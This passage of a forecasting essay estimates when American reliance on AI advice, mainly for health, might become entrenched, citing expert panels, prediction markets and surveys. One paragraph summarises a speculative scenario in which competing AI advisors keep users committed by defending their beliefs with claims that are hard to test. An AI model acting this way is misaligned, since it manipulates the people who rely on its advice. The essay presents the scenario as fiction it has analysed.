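*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of relevant forecasts, from a panel of 339 experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Experts also expected 15% of adults to use AI daily for companionship or emotional support by 2030, and 30% by 2040, up from 6%. This is the forecast closest to personal advice, although someone can talk to a chatbot for company without following its suggestions.

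Forecasts on public sites vary widely. Traders on Manifold, which uses play money, have bet on the panel's question about work hours in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* They put a 44% chance on a share below 20%, and a 20% chance on "other", which presumably means more than half of all work hours. On Metaculus, *What percentage of workers will report that they use AI daily* has an estimate of 71.4% for 2029, from only 12 forecasters. This is compatible with the experts' 18%, because the two would match if daily users had AI's help for a quarter of their working time.

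The research company EMARKETER expects much slower growth than Pew's surveys have recently shown. According to its *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*, almost 60% of American internet users will use generative AI by 2030. Pew's figure for all adults could reach 60% as early as February 2027 if growth continues at its recent pace.

Anderson and Rainie (2026) report the most dramatic numbers in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, based on a canvassing of experts for Elon University between December 2025 and February 2026. Of those who answered, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life within ten years, and 56% expected it to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. That wording is broad enough to include a navigation app influencing a journey or a spam filter influencing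 which messages people read. The 56% isn't a ten-year forecast, because each respondent answered for the period they had chosen in the previous question. Anderson and Rainie invited more than 4,000 people and heard from 386, and they describe the canvassing as non-scientific.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Anchoring, the tendency to be pulled towards a number one has just seen, may have affected the forecast for work hours. Murphy and colleagues told panelists that AI was assisting with 2% of work hours, but a revised study later put the figure at about 4%. Experts who had seen the higher number might have forecast more than 18%.

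### How earlier forecasts have fared

A recent forecast of what AI can do already looks too cautious. In spring 2026, the same panel predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), but a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026 also raised their forecast of AI's impact by 2040, though only from 7.9 to 8.1 on a scale where 8 stands for a technology as important as electricity.

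Statistical fits tend to underestimate a technology's eventual adoption, while people who reason from what a technology can do tend to expect it to spread too quickly. *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways* (2020) criticises a well-known 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. Frey and Osborne had asked a small group of machine learning experts which of 70 occupations computers could fully automate. That doesn't establish how soon employers will let computers do those jobs, and the paper argues that forecasters too often assume it will happen quickly.

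Even companies can be too optimistic about their own products. The Information's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* reports that OpenAI missed its goal, though seven months is a small delay for growth on that scale.

Forecasters should avoid inferring the date of entrenchment from the pace of AI progress. People have to adopt a better model, get used to it and stop checking it before they depend on it, and their alternatives have to disappear. Each of these steps can take longer than building the model did. The panel's adoption forecasts for 2030 will be a useful test, but nobody can score them yet.

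### Could it happen within a few years?

The case for early entrenchment is that habits are changing quickly, and that this doesn't require AI to become much more capable. Monthly use of AI for health nearly doubled in two years, young users mostly don't follow up with a provider, and participants in the puzzle experiment accepted about four in five of the wrong answers they received.

*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025) describes an imagined scenario in which deference to AI deepens by 2028. Political groups and companies each use an AI that reasons in line with their own outlook. At first, the most accurate AI wins bets against the others. The others then learn to agree with it on facts that people can soon check, and to defend the rest of their users' beliefs with claims that are very hard to test. The AIs compete for undecided people until most people have each committed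 to a system, which they defer to more and more. Gooen labels this speculative fiction. It is a useful account of how competition between AI advisors could fail to protect their users, but it provides no evidence for the date.

The early view's weakness is that it relies almost entirely on A and U. Habits can change within months, but clinics, libraries and skilled people take longer to disappear. In May 2026, 71% of adults still told KFF they used AI for health information only occasionally or never.

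### Could it level off, as online health searching did?

People who use AI for health mostly add it to what they already do. A Pew survey from October 2025, described in Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*, found that 85% of adults got health information from providers at least sometimes, 60% from major health websites and 22% from chatbots. Raynes and Maese found that 59% of recent users had used AI for research before seeing a doctor and 56% after a visit. Nearly half of those who had used AI for health said it made them more confident when talking to a provider. If this continues, using AI could become as ordinary as using a health website without replacing providers.

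Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* also forecasts slower growth in the United States than worldwide, because fewer people there have yet to adopt LLMs. It cites the 30% of internet users in high-income countries who were using ChatGPT weekly by mid-2025, but that still leaves 70% who were not. Older Americans, the group with the most medical questions, also have plenty of room to catch up. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of people aged 65 and over who use ChatGPT rose from 10% in 2025 to 19% in 2026.

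A plateau in chatbot use could also hide growing reliance on AI. Among recent users in Raynes and Maese's survey, 55% had got health information from AI built into a web search. The share of adults who search for health information online stayed near 60% for years, and it could stay there while AI came to write most of the answers.

### Could it be limited to some subjects or some people?

People already rely on AI far more for some things than for others. In Pew's 2026 surveys, 34% of adults used chatbots for health, 13% for news and about one in ten for emotional support. Some fields also have better alternatives to AI than others. Programmers have lost a large part of their main public forum, while patients still need a human for a prescription or a scan.

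Even within health care, people's reasons for using AI differ by income. Of recent AI health users in households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% told Gallup they had used it because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. Among all adults, 22% use chatbots to get health information at little or no cost, according to Pew Research Center's *Reasons for using chatbots for health span convenience, cost and medical advice* (2026). A national average of 5% could therefore combine a small share of rich people with a large share of poor people. For now this is mostly unmet need. It would become entrenchment if governments or insurers began to treat a free chatbot as sufficient reason not to provide a clinic.

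### Could it happen without anyone choosing it?

Institutions can make people depend on AI advice without persuading them to trust it. Erhardt Graeff, who teaches social and computer science at Olin College of Engineering, makes this argument in *Epistemic Vigilance*, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's collection of essays from the Elon canvassing. He expects AI to spread because companies are building it into email, workplace software, teaching platforms and financial services, and he thinks opting out will be unrealistic for most people. Wealthy families may be the exception, as some already limit their children's screen time.

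Graeff offers an opinion and not data, but it fits the spread of AI summaries in search and the experiment on default search engines.

Surveys of individuals would be slow to detect entrenchment. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *What will the percent of US workers that use AI daily be* say one reason to expect lower figures is that people will stop thinking of familiar features as AI. The timing of entrenchment would depend on contracts and budgets. A health insurer could replace its nurse helpline with a chatbot within a year, and its customers' attitudes to AI would hardly matter.

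### An estimate

Reliance on AI seems most likely to become entrenched in particular areas first, mainly through decisions by institutions. For American adults, a reasonable estimate is a 5% chance that reliance will meet all three parts of the test across most everyday advice by the end of 2030. The chance that it will meet them for at least one common kind of advice, such as help with minor illnesses, is about 25%. By the end of 2040, those chances might be 25% and 60%.

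The figures for 2030 are low because human alternatives have been declining slowly and most adults will still have grown up without chatbots. The figures for 2040 are higher because institutions will have had time to dismantle their older services. All four are judgements, and someone who knows the same evidence could reasonably halve them.

### What changes if AI keeps improving

As an AI advisor improves, deferring to it becomes more sensible, and people lose more by giving it up. Suppose an AI gives sound advice 90% of the time, and a person's best alternative does so 85% of the time. Without the AI, that person would lose five percentage points of accuracy. If the AI improves to 98%, the loss would be 13 points.

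Checking becomes less rewarding as the AI improves. When the AI is 90% accurate, a person finds one error on average for every ten answers they check. At 98%, they have to check fifty. Suppose people respond by accepting 58% of answers unchecked instead of 42%. If errors are equally common in checked and unchecked answers, the share of all answers that are both wrong and unchecked falls from 4.2% to about 1.2%. People are better off, and their behaviour is reasonable. But if the AI's accuracy later falls back to 90% and their habits don't change, the share rises to 5.8%, which is higher than before the AI improved.

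Experts and the public may disagree about AI's effects partly because people could make better decisions with AI but worse ones without it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, 58% of experts expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of the public. Another 39% of the public expected people to get worse. The question as reported doesn't separate decisions made with AI from those made without it, so both groups could be right.

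Much better AI would also make entrenchment harder to recognise. The institute asked when most of its panelists will agree that an AI can outperform nine in ten professionals on almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2039. Once such an advisor exists, most people who stay with it will do so because it is better, so their staying will be little evidence of whether they would leave a worse one. It would then matter more whether enough people could still notice a failure and manage without the AI while somebody fixed it.

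### Questions that a survey could settle

Forecasts are easy to score only if the question is precise. Manifold's *Will more than half the US population actively work with AI daily* was vague enough that traders had to ask whether "daily" meant every day or most days, and one bet on yes partly because shops might give their staff AI-generated task lists. The following questions use measurements that already exist or that a pollster could easily add.

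**Will a KFF poll conducted in the first half of 2028 find that at least 41% of American adults use AI tools or chatbots for health information at least monthly?** The figure was 29% in May 2026. The curves used above give about 38% for May 2028 with the low ceiling and 44% with the high one, so the poll result would help show which curve fits better. A reasonable forecast is a 45% chance of yes. The forecast is void if KFF changes the wording of its survey question or doesn't ask it again.

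**Will a West Health-Gallup survey conducted in 2028 find that at least 20% of recent AI health users skipped a visit because of AI advice?** Respondents report whether, in the past 30 days, AI advice led them not to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen." The figure was 14% in late 2025. Users may grow more confident, but newcomers may be more cautious, so a reasonable forecast is a 30% chance. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* warns that the survey method has varied between waves, so only a wave that uses the 2025 method should count.

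**Will at least 10% of American adults say that they acted on AI health advice in the past year without checking it anywhere, and had nobody else they could have asked within a week?** The first survey to ask this of at least 1,000 randomly chosen adults by 31 December 2029 would decide the answer, and the question is void if no such survey exists. A reasonable forecast is a 15% chance of yes. This is the only one of the three questions that would measure the missing factor, N, and a pollster could ask it next month.
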